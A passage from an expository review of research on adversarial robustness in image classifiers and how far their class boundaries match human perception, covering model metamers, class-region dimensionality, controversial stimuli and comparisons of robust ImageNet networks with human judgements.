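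The CIFAR-10 numbers support a weaker version of this argument. Only the deceptive images, about 2.8% of the test set, had clearly turned into something else. When nobody can tell what an image shows, it is hard to call the original label wrong, and Tramèr and colleagues' definition of an invariance-based example excludes such cases. By this stricter count, a model has to disagree with people only to score above about 97%. Between 90% and 97%, it could raise its score by identifying the original class of images that people can't make out.

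The actual limit could also be lower than 90%. The viewers saw only images on which the network had changed its answer, so the study couldn't detect the most relevant kind of failure, in which the network keeps its answer when people would change theirs. Some of the other 7,371 images may have such invariance-based adversarial examples inside the ball. Tramèr's team searched for them on MNIST, but this study did not. The score of 73.71% may therefore already include some images on which the network disagrees with people.

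A limit on human performance does not impose one on models. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, but their human study shows this only for a model that shares people's judgements. A model that ignores changes to the image could score higher, as the network trained at a radius of 0.4 did on MNIST. The scaling law and the human study may therefore both give 90% by coincidence. Either figure could easily change by several points, and the other would not have to change with it.

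If 7.3% of the test set is invalid, chance in the choice of images adds an uncertainty of only about half a percentage point either way. Having only three viewers, all from the team that ran the study, is a much bigger problem. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this and put some of the images online as a public quiz.

They also noticed that training can produce invalid images. In one example, the ten-step attack used in training changed a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the label remained "horse". More data won't fix this if the attack damages new images in the same way, because the network would still learn the wrong invariance. They describe this finding as preliminary and don't say how common such images are.

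### Models trained on billions of pictures

Training sets taken from the web are far larger than anything used for CIFAR-10, and they are also more varied. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested them on ImageNet classes with six kinds of change, none of them limited by a norm:

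- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- half-transparent circles laid over the picture
- half-transparent patterns of polygons
- objects cut out and pasted onto plain or noisy backgrounds
- common corruptions such as blur, noise and weather
- paintings, sketches and other renditions of the object

The measure is the attack success rate, the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong after the image is changed. The results describe average difficulty and aren't comparable with robust accuracy, because nobody searched for the change that would lower each model's accuracy the most.

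Across the 36 models, this rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. Zimmerli and colleagues write both figures with a percent sign, but their formulas show that they are percentage points. By the data formula, increasing the training data from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower the rate from about 36% to 23%.

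Large models usually have large training sets, so these two figures partly measure the same thing. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the effect of ten times more data dropped to 0.46 points, while the effect of size remained at 12.5. The fit probably understates the effect of data. Two of their CLIP models, which learn to match web pictures with captions, share an architecture but were trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images. Their rates were 27.1% and 24.3% respectively, or a difference of about 3.5 points for a tenfold increase in data. A pair of BEiTv2 models, only one of which also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, gives about 5 points. Two pairs are little evidence, but each compares models with the same architecture, which a fit across 36 very different models can't do.

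The largest DINOv2 model, trained without labels on 142 million curated images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not match it. Most CLIP models did worse than the trend predicted for their amount of data, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the poor quality of uncurated web images. This is plausible, but DINOv2 also differs from the CLIP models in its training method, and its largest version is one of the biggest models in the study. SwinV2-L had a rate of 16.8% after training with labels on only 14 million images, so architecture and training method also matter.

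Selecting images can also do harm. One CLIP model trained on 2 billion filtered pictures had about the same overall rate as one trained on 2.5 billion less strictly filtered pictures, but it lost more of its correct answers to the circles (50.4% compared with 46.7%). Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter removed photographs of partly hidden objects, leaving the model fewer examples to learn from.

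### Six people and a polygon mask

Zimmerli and colleagues also asked six people to classify pictures under one of the polygon patterns, with 25 pictures at each opacity and no time limit. The people and the models chose from the same ten classes. One of the models was a ResNet50, an older and fairly small network, that the team had trained further on pictures with a different polygon pattern. The table shows accuracy at each opacity, where 255 would hide the picture completely.

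| Opacity | People | DINOv2-B | ResNet50 trained on masks | CLIP | Ordinary ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 96.3% | 89.3% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 87.4% | 52.1% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 86.5% | 87.2% | 69.1% | 26.2% |

In Zimmerli and colleagues' results, people outperformed every model only at an opacity of 128, although the paper concludes that they did so consistently. At 64, DINOv2-B and the specially trained ResNet50 both did better than people, and the latter still did at 96. People's 93.3% at 128 is based on 150 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 96% even if every answer is independent. People clearly outperformed the ordinary ResNet50, but their lead over the best two models is small and uncertain.

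The ResNet50 came close to people after training on masks. That training also helped with masks of other shapes and strengths, but much less with new colours. DINOv2-B came close without any training on masks. The comparison with people left out the two largest DINOv2 models. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, DINOv2-B lost 60.2% of its correct answers under this mask at an opacity of 128, while the largest version lost only 18.3%, so the largest might well have matched the six people.

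## Images a network groups together and people keep apart

Attacks inside an Lp ball test only small changes to a picture that people can name. A network may also give confident answers to images that are far from any photograph and look like nothing to people. To find such images, researchers start from random noise and adjust it until the network responds as it does to a real object. Then they ask people what they see. If people see the object too, the network has ignored only differences that people also ignore, but if they see noise, it has grouped together images that people keep apart.

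A network that classifies a noise image as a cat does so without anything people would use to recognise a cat. This fault is similar to the one in invariance-based adversarial examples, but the noise image is not one of them, because it lies far outside the ball and people see no object in it.

### Building an image from a network's responses

In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical because they produce the same response in the eye. Feather, Durango and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). A model metamer is an image or sound that produces almost the same activations as a natural one at a chosen stage of a network.

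If one stage computes only the sum of two pixels, the pairs (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) both give 1.0. Later stages receive only that sum, so they respond identically to both pairs. Real stages discard information in more complicated ways, but later stages still can't recover it. The set of metamers for a photograph can therefore grow from stage to stage but not shrink.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested many more networks. For images, their procedure runs as follows:

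1. Feed a photograph to the network and record the activations A at the chosen stage.
2. Start a new image as random noise, with values scattered closely around mid-grey.
3. Feed the new image to the network, record its activations A′ at the same stage, and compute the mismatch ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖.
4. Change the pixels in the direction that reduces the mismatch, by an L2 distance of at most 1.
5. Repeat for 24,000 steps, halving the largest permitted step after every 3,000.

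The network's weights stay fixed, and the new image may differ from the photograph by any amount. The match between their activations is never perfect, so Feather and colleagues kept only metamers that passed two checks. First, the activations had to match much better than chance on three measures, with a million random pairs of training examples as the baseline for chance. Second, the network had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same class.

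The fair requirement is that people name the same object in a metamer as in its photograph. The researchers didn't ask whether the two looked identical. People can tell two pictures of a cat apart by details that have nothing to do with its being a cat, and a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve those details. Meeting the requirement proves little, because a program that merely copied its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamer of a photograph would be the photograph itself.

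### What people recognised

Feather and colleagues used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, knife and truck. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a noise pattern for another 300 milliseconds, and then chose one of 16 icons. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. The analysis covers 270 people in 12 online experiments. On unaltered photographs, their accuracy at least matched the 89% the team had measured in the laboratory. Guessing would give about 6%.

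The first ten networks were ordinary classifiers, five trained on ImageNet and five pretrained on larger datasets. For all ten, metamers from early stages closely resembled the photographs. People recognized the metamers less often with each later stage, until they were nearly guessing, although the networks still classified the metamers as easily as the photographs. Many of the late-stage images look like noise. People's wrong answers to them followed no detectable pattern, so there is no sign that any remaining trace of the object influenced their choices.

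Four of the first five networks ranked among the top 11 on a benchmark for predicting brain responses to images. So a network can predict how the visual system responds to natural pictures and still discard information that people need to recognise an object.

Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result. Participants heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possible words. Metamers from late stages sound like noise, and participants recognised far fewer words in them.

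Feather and colleagues tested two possible causes: training with labels, and the tendency of networks to rely on texture more than shape. Li and colleagues had found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness without labels, so networks trained without labels might have had more human-like invariances. Four such networks, which learn to respond similarly to different crops of the same picture, did no better at the final stages. Training on pictures with altered textures reduces the reliance on texture, but it didn't make the metamers any easier to recognise.

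### What adversarial training changes

People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained image networks in the main comparison more easily than those from ordinary networks. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this effect, so the benefit depends on using the worst changes an attack can find. People still named late-stage metamers less reliably than photographs. The 16-icon test is also lenient, because a vague outline can be enough to rule out most options.

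Feather and colleagues also added a penalty for sharp differences between neighbouring pixels to the search for an ordinary network's metamers, without changing the network itself. These metamers were smoother and easier to recognise than those found without the penalty, but still harder to recognise than those from an adversarially trained network. Adversarial training therefore does more than remove fine-grained noise from the metamers.

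Training speech recognition networks with attacks that changed the raw sound wave helped in most cases. Attacks that changed the output of a simulated inner ear, which splits the sound into frequencies, helped more.

If robustness itself made metamers recognisable, the most robust networks should have the most recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness makes metamers more recognisable. With only 25 networks, however, the result is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate link remains possible.

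A comparison of two modified versions of the network AlexNet gives more direct evidence. One version smooths its internal signals before reducing their resolution, to prevent a distortion called aliasing. The other begins with filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. Both resist attacks about equally well, and better than the original AlexNet, but people recognised the metamers of the smoothed version much more often than those of the other. Most of the difference was at intermediate stages, and the final stages improved little.

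A network can have one of these properties without the other because they concern different sets of images. Robustness requires the network to give the same answer for the original and for any image that people can't tell from it. The metamer test uses images that produce the same response in the network as the original, and measures whether people also give them the same answer. The classifier that always answers "3" is perfectly robust, but every possible image is a metamer of every 3 at its output.

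### Invariances specific to one network

Feather and colleagues noticed in 2019 that networks stop recognising each other's metamers at roughly the stage where people do. The 2023 study confirmed this on a larger scale. Other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet50 but did better on those from adversarially trained networks. Across 219 stages of different image networks, the metamers that people recognised most often tended to be those that other networks also recognised.

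Much of what an ordinary network ignores is peculiar to that network, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these peculiarities. This resembles Nakkiran's adversarial examples that fool one network but not ten similar ones. Showing metamers to other networks first may therefore be an easy way to screen for those that people won't recognise.

Matching several networks at once should then leave less room for noise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) does this by switching to a different network every few steps of the search. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, while those made for a group could look natural and recognisable. The method doesn't change the networks themselves, so each would still respond to its own noise-like metamers as it does to real objects.

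Each person might also have their own peculiar invariances. If so, noise-like metamers would be a normal by-product of recognition rather than a sign of a gap between networks and people. Nobody can test this by making metamers for an individual brain, because the method needs full access to the brain's internal responses. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture reduce these peculiar invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many. This makes the possibility less likely but doesn't rule it out.

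### How the search affects the result

Different searches can give very different impressions of the same network. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, traced conflicting results in earlier work to the loss that researchers used to make their images. In its general form, this loss is

L(x) = ‖g(x_t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x_t)‖ + λR(x)

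Here x_t is the photograph, x is the new image, g gives the network's activations, and λ sets the strength of an extra term, R. Nanda and colleagues compared three choices of R:

- With R = 0, only the match in activations counts, as in the metamer studies.
- A smoothing term penalises fine detail, which makes the result look more natural.
- An opposing term rewards images that look different from the photograph according to LPIPS, a distance fitted to human similarity judgements.

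They then used LPIPS to measure what share of the new images were closer to the photograph than to the starting noise. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Robust accuracy | R = 0 | Smoothing term | Opposing term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, adversarially trained | 53% | 83% | 86% | 1% |
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 51% | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| InceptionV3, adversarially trained | 51% | 23% | 65% | 3% |
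| VGG16, adversarially trained | 48% | 0% | 41% | 1% |
| DenseNet121, ordinary | 0% | 0% | 27% | 0% |

Even the ordinary network appears to share some invariances with people when the smoothing term is used, but no network appears to share many when the opposing term is used. Nanda and colleagues recommend R = 0 for comparing networks, because smoothing overstates their agreement with people and the opposing term gives almost all of them a score near zero. The R = 0 column also supports the finding that robustness scores don't predict this kind of agreement. The four adversarially trained networks are within five points of each other in robust accuracy, but their shares range from 0% to 83%.

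The near-zero scores in the last column need some caution because the search pushed the images away from the photograph in LPIPS distance, the same measure then used to score them. Nanda and colleagues show examples in which the result looks nothing like the photograph, but they surveyed people only about images made with R = 0.

In those surveys, people judged whether each new image looked more like the photograph or the starting noise. They chose the photograph for 99% of the adversarially trained DenseNet121's images, 96% of ResNet18's, 82% of InceptionV3's and 39% of VGG16's. Scoring the images with LPIPS gave lower percentages but ranked the four networks in the same order. The difference was much larger on ImageNet, where 54% of an adversarially trained ResNet50's images were closer to the photograph by LPIPS, compared with 99.5% by human judgment. An image can easily look more like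 a photograph than like noise, so these high figures don't conflict with the difficulty people had in naming metamers shown for less than a third of a second.

Nanda and colleagues also found that shortcut connections between layers, adversarial training with L2 changes, and training without labels to match altered copies of the same picture all improved agreement with human perception. Stronger hand-designed augmentation didn't help ordinary networks. VGG16, which has no shortcut connections, did badly on CIFAR-10 under every kind of robust training they tried. But on ImageNet, its adversarially trained version scored slightly above both ResNets by LPIPS, so the effect of architecture isn't consistent across datasets.

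*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search for very different images that a network treats alike. For late stages of ordinary networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers. The images were also further from the original photograph than metamers were. An ordinary network must therefore group a photograph with recognisable pictures as well as with noise, and the search method determines which kind is found.

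A single noise-like metamer is enough to prove that a network ignores something people rely on. The share of such images in a study is weaker evidence, because no search samples evenly from all the images a network treats alike. Feather and colleagues accept this limitation. They think it could distort comparisons between networks but can't explain why people fail to recognise the metamers at all.

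### All the images a network calls a cat

A metamer has to match a photograph's activations at a whole stage. Salvatore and colleagues drop that requirement and ask only for a confident answer. The class region for "cat" consists of every image x to which the network gives a cat probability above 0.9:

{x : p(cat | x) > 0.9}

They call this set a perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and followed the gradient that raises the cat probability until it passed 0.9. They collected up to a million such images for a class and measured how many directions the images vary in.

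Their main measure is the participation ratio. It starts by describing the variation along perpendicular axes, chosen so that movement along one axis is uncorrelated with movement along the others. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along these axes, the ratio is

d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

For images of three grey pixels, it works out like this:

- If the pixels vary independently with variance 1 each, the ratio is 3² / 3 = 3.
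- If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is 10² / 66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.
- If the pixels always brighten and darken together, only one variance is above zero and the ratio is 1.

The table compares class regions with natural photographs of the same kind of object or scene.

| Network | Values per image | Ratio for class region | Ratio for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
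| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 250 | About 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | About 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, larger images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

The ImageNet figures use a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9. CLIP measures how well an image matches a text, so its regions contain images whose similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" is at least 0.6. As a control, Salvatore and colleagues used the prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". Its region had about the same dimension as the regions for real descriptions, and samples from all of these regions looked like noise.

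The gibberish result shows that the huge dimension has little to do with what a prompt means, but not that CLIP would normally mistake noise for a bedroom. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 on a simple matching prompt, and white noise about 0.25. A threshold of 0.6 therefore excludes typical photographs of the thing described and leaves mainly images that a search has optimized to score unusually high.

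### Why a region with many dimensions is close to everything

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the size of these regions explains why tiny changes can fool a network. If the cat region extends in almost every direction, a picture of a truck can't be far from it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions of image space. For a random image and an ellipsoid with a random centre, the average squared distance is approximately

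(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius, the root mean square of its radii. The 6 appears because two numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. The first term comes from the D − d directions that the ellipsoid doesn't cover, where the full difference remains. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

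In their simulation D is 3,072 and the radii lie between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. The formula then gives these squared distances:

| Dimensions of the ellipsoid | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 510 |
| 250 | 470 |
| 1,500 | 262 |
| 3,060 | 13 |

Treating the ellipsoid as a sphere makes the last figure too low. In the simulation, the squared distance for an ellipsoid covering every direction was about 50.

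The calculation supports the general idea but doesn't explain adversarial examples by itself. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack at the usual radius of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by at most 1.74. The formula also predicts almost no benefit from reducing the dimension from 250 to 10. If the remaining errors of the most robust networks come from their excess dimensions, the explanation must involve something this simple model leaves out, such as the irregular shape of real class regions.

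### Eighteen networks compared

To test the idea on real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured class regions in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks had regions with a lower participation ratio, even though nobody had trained them for this. As predicted, the average squared distance from random noise to the region fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional regions towards zero for the highest. These distances are upper bounds, because the search may not reach the nearest image in the region. Starting from photographs gave similar but slightly shorter distances. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

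Most samples looked like noise, even those from robust networks. The recognisable ones came from classes with unusually low ratios. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. One with 60% robust accuracy produced a recognisable dog and horse at ratios of around 300. A network with 43% produced nothing recognisable, and its ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. This network also shows that fairly high robustness doesn't require a region with few dimensions.

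Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become fully robust until their class regions have about as few dimensions as human ones. The correlation doesn't establish this, because adversarial training could raise robustness and reduce the ratio separately, or greater robustness could itself reduce the ratio. Part of the link with distance follows from the definition, since a network that correctly classifies every image within a certain distance of a truck image can't have any of its cat region within that distance. A direct test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional regions, without using adversarial examples, and check whether their robustness improves.

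The threshold may contribute to the correlation too. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often assign their answers a probability of at least 95%, but robust ones assign only about 60% to 70% even when they classify a test image correctly. A threshold of 90% therefore includes typical photographs for an ordinary network and excludes them for a robust one. Some of the fall in dimension could come from this stricter selection.

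### What the dimension measures

The starting point of the search affects the participation ratio. Uniform noise has a ratio of almost 3,072, since every value varies equally and independently. An ordinary network's region is so close to most noise images that the search barely changes them, and the samples keep nearly the same ratio. The high dimension therefore partly reflects the short distance. The result is still important because it means that almost any noise image has a close neighbour that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

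A high ratio also doesn't mean that the region fills the space, although Salvatore and colleagues suggest it does. The four images (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) have a ratio of 3, the maximum for three pixels, but four points have no volume. The ten CIFAR-10 regions can't overlap, because two classes can't both have a probability above 0.9, so at most one region could fill more than half of image space. Yet in the ordinary network all ten have a ratio of around 3,060.

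Their second measure is harder to inflate in this way. It compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a region of d dimensions, the second distance is typically 2^(1/d) times the first, so it is 7% larger when d = 10 but only 0.14% larger when d = 500. The measure gives at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary network, about 150 for the most robust ones and just over 20 for photographs.

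The network figures are lower bounds, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension and the estimates were still rising at a million samples. Salvatore and colleagues expect the networks to stay in the same order with more samples, since the order was the same at every sample size they tried. That order can't come from differences in true dimension, because every class region that contains an image has the full 3,072 dimensions, in robust and ordinary networks alike. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so an image with a probability of 0.95 stays above 0.9 after a small enough change in any direction. The estimates must reflect how thick the region is in each direction, compared with the gaps between samples.

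The same reasoning applies to people, who would still recognise a photograph of a cat after a tiny change to any of its pixel values. The figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, which are only a small part of what people would confidently call a cat, since drawings, silhouettes and cats in impossible colours also count. People should be able to name the cat in most images made by filling one half with the same clear picture of a cat and the other half with random noise. Those images have a participation ratio of 1,536, about six times that of the most robust networks' regions.

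Even with this example, the human region is smaller than a network's, because people wouldn't call the noise alone a cat. The samples are better evidence of that difference than the ratio of 3,060 to 10. Salvatore and colleagues judged them by eye, without a panel of viewers, but few people would dispute their judgment of pictures that look like plain noise. It is less clear how many samples from the most robust networks people could name. A forced-choice test like the one Feather and colleagues used would measure this.

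## Robust ImageNet classifiers set against human choices

When a network confidently labels noise as a cat, the mistake doesn't show where its boundary between cats and dogs lies. Classifiers learn to tell classes of object apart, and few train on images that contain no object. A more direct comparison with people needs images in which people see an object, chosen so that models are likely to misidentify it.

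### Making two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, find such images by comparing two models. A controversial stimulus is an image that the two models confidently put in different classes. Accurate models give nearly the same answers on ordinary test images, so those images can't show which model is more like people. On a controversial stimulus, at least one of the two models must disagree with a human viewer.

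To find an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3, Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed the pixels to raise this score:

c(x) = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability model A assigns to the image containing a 7. The score has four terms because the models in this study could report several digits at once, or none. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, while B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 7, the terms are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is the smallest of these, 0.7, which is just below the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues treated as controversial enough.

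An adversarial example is a special case of a controversial stimulus in which the true label replaces the second model. People can't label the image at every step of a search, so the usual attacks assume that the true label stays the same inside an Lp ball. A search for controversial stimuli needs neither that assumption nor a limit on distance, because people only have to judge the finished image. People may disagree with both models. In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that an image one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7 may look like nothing to people, which exposes a weakness in both models.

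Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST models with 30 people and seven CIFAR-10 models with 60. Participants rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten classes, and each model's score was the average correlation between its probabilities and their ratings. When the search paired two ordinary networks, the images usually looked meaningless to people. ABS, which learns a generative model of each digit, predicted people's ratings best on MNIST. However, on Tramèr and colleagues' relabelled L∞ digits, it agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. On CIFAR-10, the best model was a hybrid that learns both to classify images and to estimate how likely an image is to occur.

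Adversarial training seems to have helped on CIFAR-10, where the two networks trained this way ranked just below the hybrid and above the ordinary networks. On the controversial images alone, they didn't differ significantly from the hybrid. On MNIST, a network trained against L2 changes ranked fourth, but one trained against L∞ changes fell into the next group, which did significantly worse.

### How well people predict each other

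People don't always agree about an image, so even a perfect model of human vision couldn't match every answer. The human noise ceiling measures how well other people's answers predict one person's. Researchers usually estimate a lower and an upper bound. Suppose ten people label an image either "lion" or "frog":

- For the lower bound, the majority of the other nine people predicts each person's answer.
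- For the upper bound, the majority of all ten predicts it, so each person's own answer helps.

If eight of the ten people choose "lion", both bounds are 80%. If the ten split five to five, only four of the other nine agree with any given person, so the lower bound is 0%. The upper bound counts a tie as half right, so it is 50%.

According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, the true model's expected score lies between the ceiling's lower and upper bounds, because the upper bound is fitted to the same answers it predicts. A model that doesn't score significantly below the ceiling can't be rejected without more data. All 16 models that Golan and colleagues tested scored significantly below even the lower bound.

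### Four robust networks and an image generator

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ImageNet and compared only robust networks. Earlier searches that set two robust networks against each other often produced images in which people couldn't recognise anything. The team therefore searched among the inputs to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, rather than among pixels, so that every result contains something that looks like an object.

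They chose four networks that had all been trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255, and eight ImageNet classes. Four were animals (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four were vehicles (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). For each image, the search worked like this:

1. Pick two networks and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for A and "frog" for B.
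2. Draw 22 candidate inputs to the generator. Each has 128 numbers that set the details of the picture and two that set the mix of the two classes.
3. Generate the pictures, run both networks on them, and compute the loss −log p_A(lion) − log p_B(frog) for each.
4. Move the next draw towards the inputs with the lowest loss, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.

The loss is 0.33 when the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and it approaches zero only when both approach 1. The search uses no gradients, so misleading gradients don't protect a network against it.

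The four networks form six pairs, and the eight classes form 56 ordered pairs. Keeping the three most controversial images for each combination of network pair and class pair gave 1,008 images (6 × 56 × 3). Each network was a target for 504 of them.

Sixty people each judged 168 images online with no time limit, and every image received ten judgements. Participants chose between the two target classes and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. They didn't know that the two labels came from two models that disagreed.

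### A score that had to be near 50%

The table shows how often each network's answers matched those of individual people on the images made to target that network. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ImageNet radius of 4/255.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
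| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

The lower bound of the noise ceiling on these images was between 85.0% and 86.8%. The four networks' scores average 50.0%, but the design of the test makes an average near 50% unavoidable. The two target networks always give opposite answers and participants had to choose one of the two, so every choice agrees with exactly one network. Each of the four networks was a target equally often. The average therefore doesn't show that robust networks predict what people see no better than chance. It would be the same if all four matched people on 99 of every 100 photographs, because the search keeps only images on which the two networks disagree.

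The individual scores could still have differed widely. Reznik and colleagues showed this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's predictions, with a realistic amount of disagreement between people. That network scored 85.5% to 87.9% on its own images, which means the other three averaged about 38%. With real participants, no network differed significantly from 50%. In the six head-to-head pairings, the more successful network received at most 57.9% of people's choices, and none of the splits was significantly uneven. None of the four networks therefore stood out as closer to people than the others.

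The four scores were still between 45.3% and 54.5% on images that all ten people labelled the same way, and between 48.0% and 52.6% on choices that people marked as certain. People's guesses on unclear images therefore probably had not obscured a better network.

A second measure also takes confidence into account. It ranks one person's answers and the network's separately, from least to most certain, and gives each rank a plus or minus sign for the class chosen. It then multiplies the two signed ranks for each image, adds up the products, and divides by the largest possible total. For example, if a person's signed ranks on three images are +3, +2 and −1 and a network's are +3, −1 and +2, the score is (9 − 2 − 2)/14, or 0.36. The score is positive even though the two agree on only one image, because both are surest about that image.

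This measure doesn't have to average out at chance, because two networks that give different answers can also differ in confidence. The scores for ConvNeXt-L (0.15) and ResNet-101 (0.10) were significantly above zero, but those for Swin-L (0.07) and ViT-B/16 (0.02) were not. So the two convolutional networks, which process an image with small repeated filters, tended to be slightly more confident when people agreed with their answers.

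### Images aimed at other networks

The images aimed at other networks are a better guide to the size of the gap, because the design does not fix a network's score on them. Agreement with people ranged from 64.6% to 72.0% across the four networks, each scored on the 504 images made without it. All four were significantly above chance and significantly below the noise ceiling.

Reznik and colleagues then tested another 17 robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. They took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks on its L∞ list and removed seven: ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L themselves, a smaller variant of each, and three networks built on those two.

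| Comparison on all 1,008 images | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 81.3% |
| One person and the majority of the other nine | 85.9% |
| One person and one of the 17 networks, on average | 67.3% |
| One person and the best of the 17 networks | 73.2% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

The comparison with pairs of people is the fairest, because a majority vote averages out individual quirks, which a single network cannot do. The average gap is 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0), and even the best network agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other. Most of the images were clear enough to judge. With ten judgements per image, the two bounds of the noise ceiling differ only on images where people split evenly. The bounds were 85.9% and 88.1%, so people can have split evenly on only about 4% of the images.

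These images are still far from a random sample. At least one strong robust network disagrees with the majority on nearly all of them, and other networks may make the same mistake. The gap would probably be much smaller on ordinary photographs of lions and frogs.

The two-way choice, by contrast, may have raised the networks' agreement with people. A network counted as choosing "lion" if it rated "lion" above "frog", even if its top answer among the 1,000 ImageNet classes was something else. People had no way to answer "neither". More options might also have lowered agreement among people.

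The study also included no ordinary networks for comparison. It can therefore show that robust training is not enough to give a network human-like class boundaries, but it cannot show whether such training moves the boundaries closer to people's or further away.

### Higher robust accuracy, no clear gain

Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between the robustness of the 17 networks and their agreement with people. They tested two measures of agreement against network size, ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With only 17 networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant, even without a correction for multiple tests, so they could have missed a moderate link. Feather and colleagues could also have missed one in their comparison of 25 robust networks.

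The original four networks also show no sign of a link between robustness and agreement with people. On the images aimed at other networks, ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L, the most robust.

Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to the adversarial training loss, which penalises a changed answer only inside the balls around the training photographs. A generated picture of something between a lion and a frog lies far outside all of those balls, so the robustness requirement does not directly determine where one class should end and the next begin. Two networks can be equally robust around every lion and frog photograph, yet divide the space between them differently. A network can therefore disagree with people on these images without failing the standard robustness test.

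This explains how robust networks can differ from people, but not why people largely agree with each other on such odd pictures. People may agree because they have learned what lions and frogs look like in general, as well as what tells them apart. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model the images of each class, as the best models in Golan and colleagues' study did. It is still unknown whether that would bring class boundaries on ImageNet closer to people's.

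The results cover only one threat model, L∞ changes of up to 4/255. The networks were pretrained with different recipes, and there was only one trained copy of each, so the differences between them can't be attributed to architecture. Another copy trained from a different random start might have scored differently.

### 144 models and 105 benchmarks

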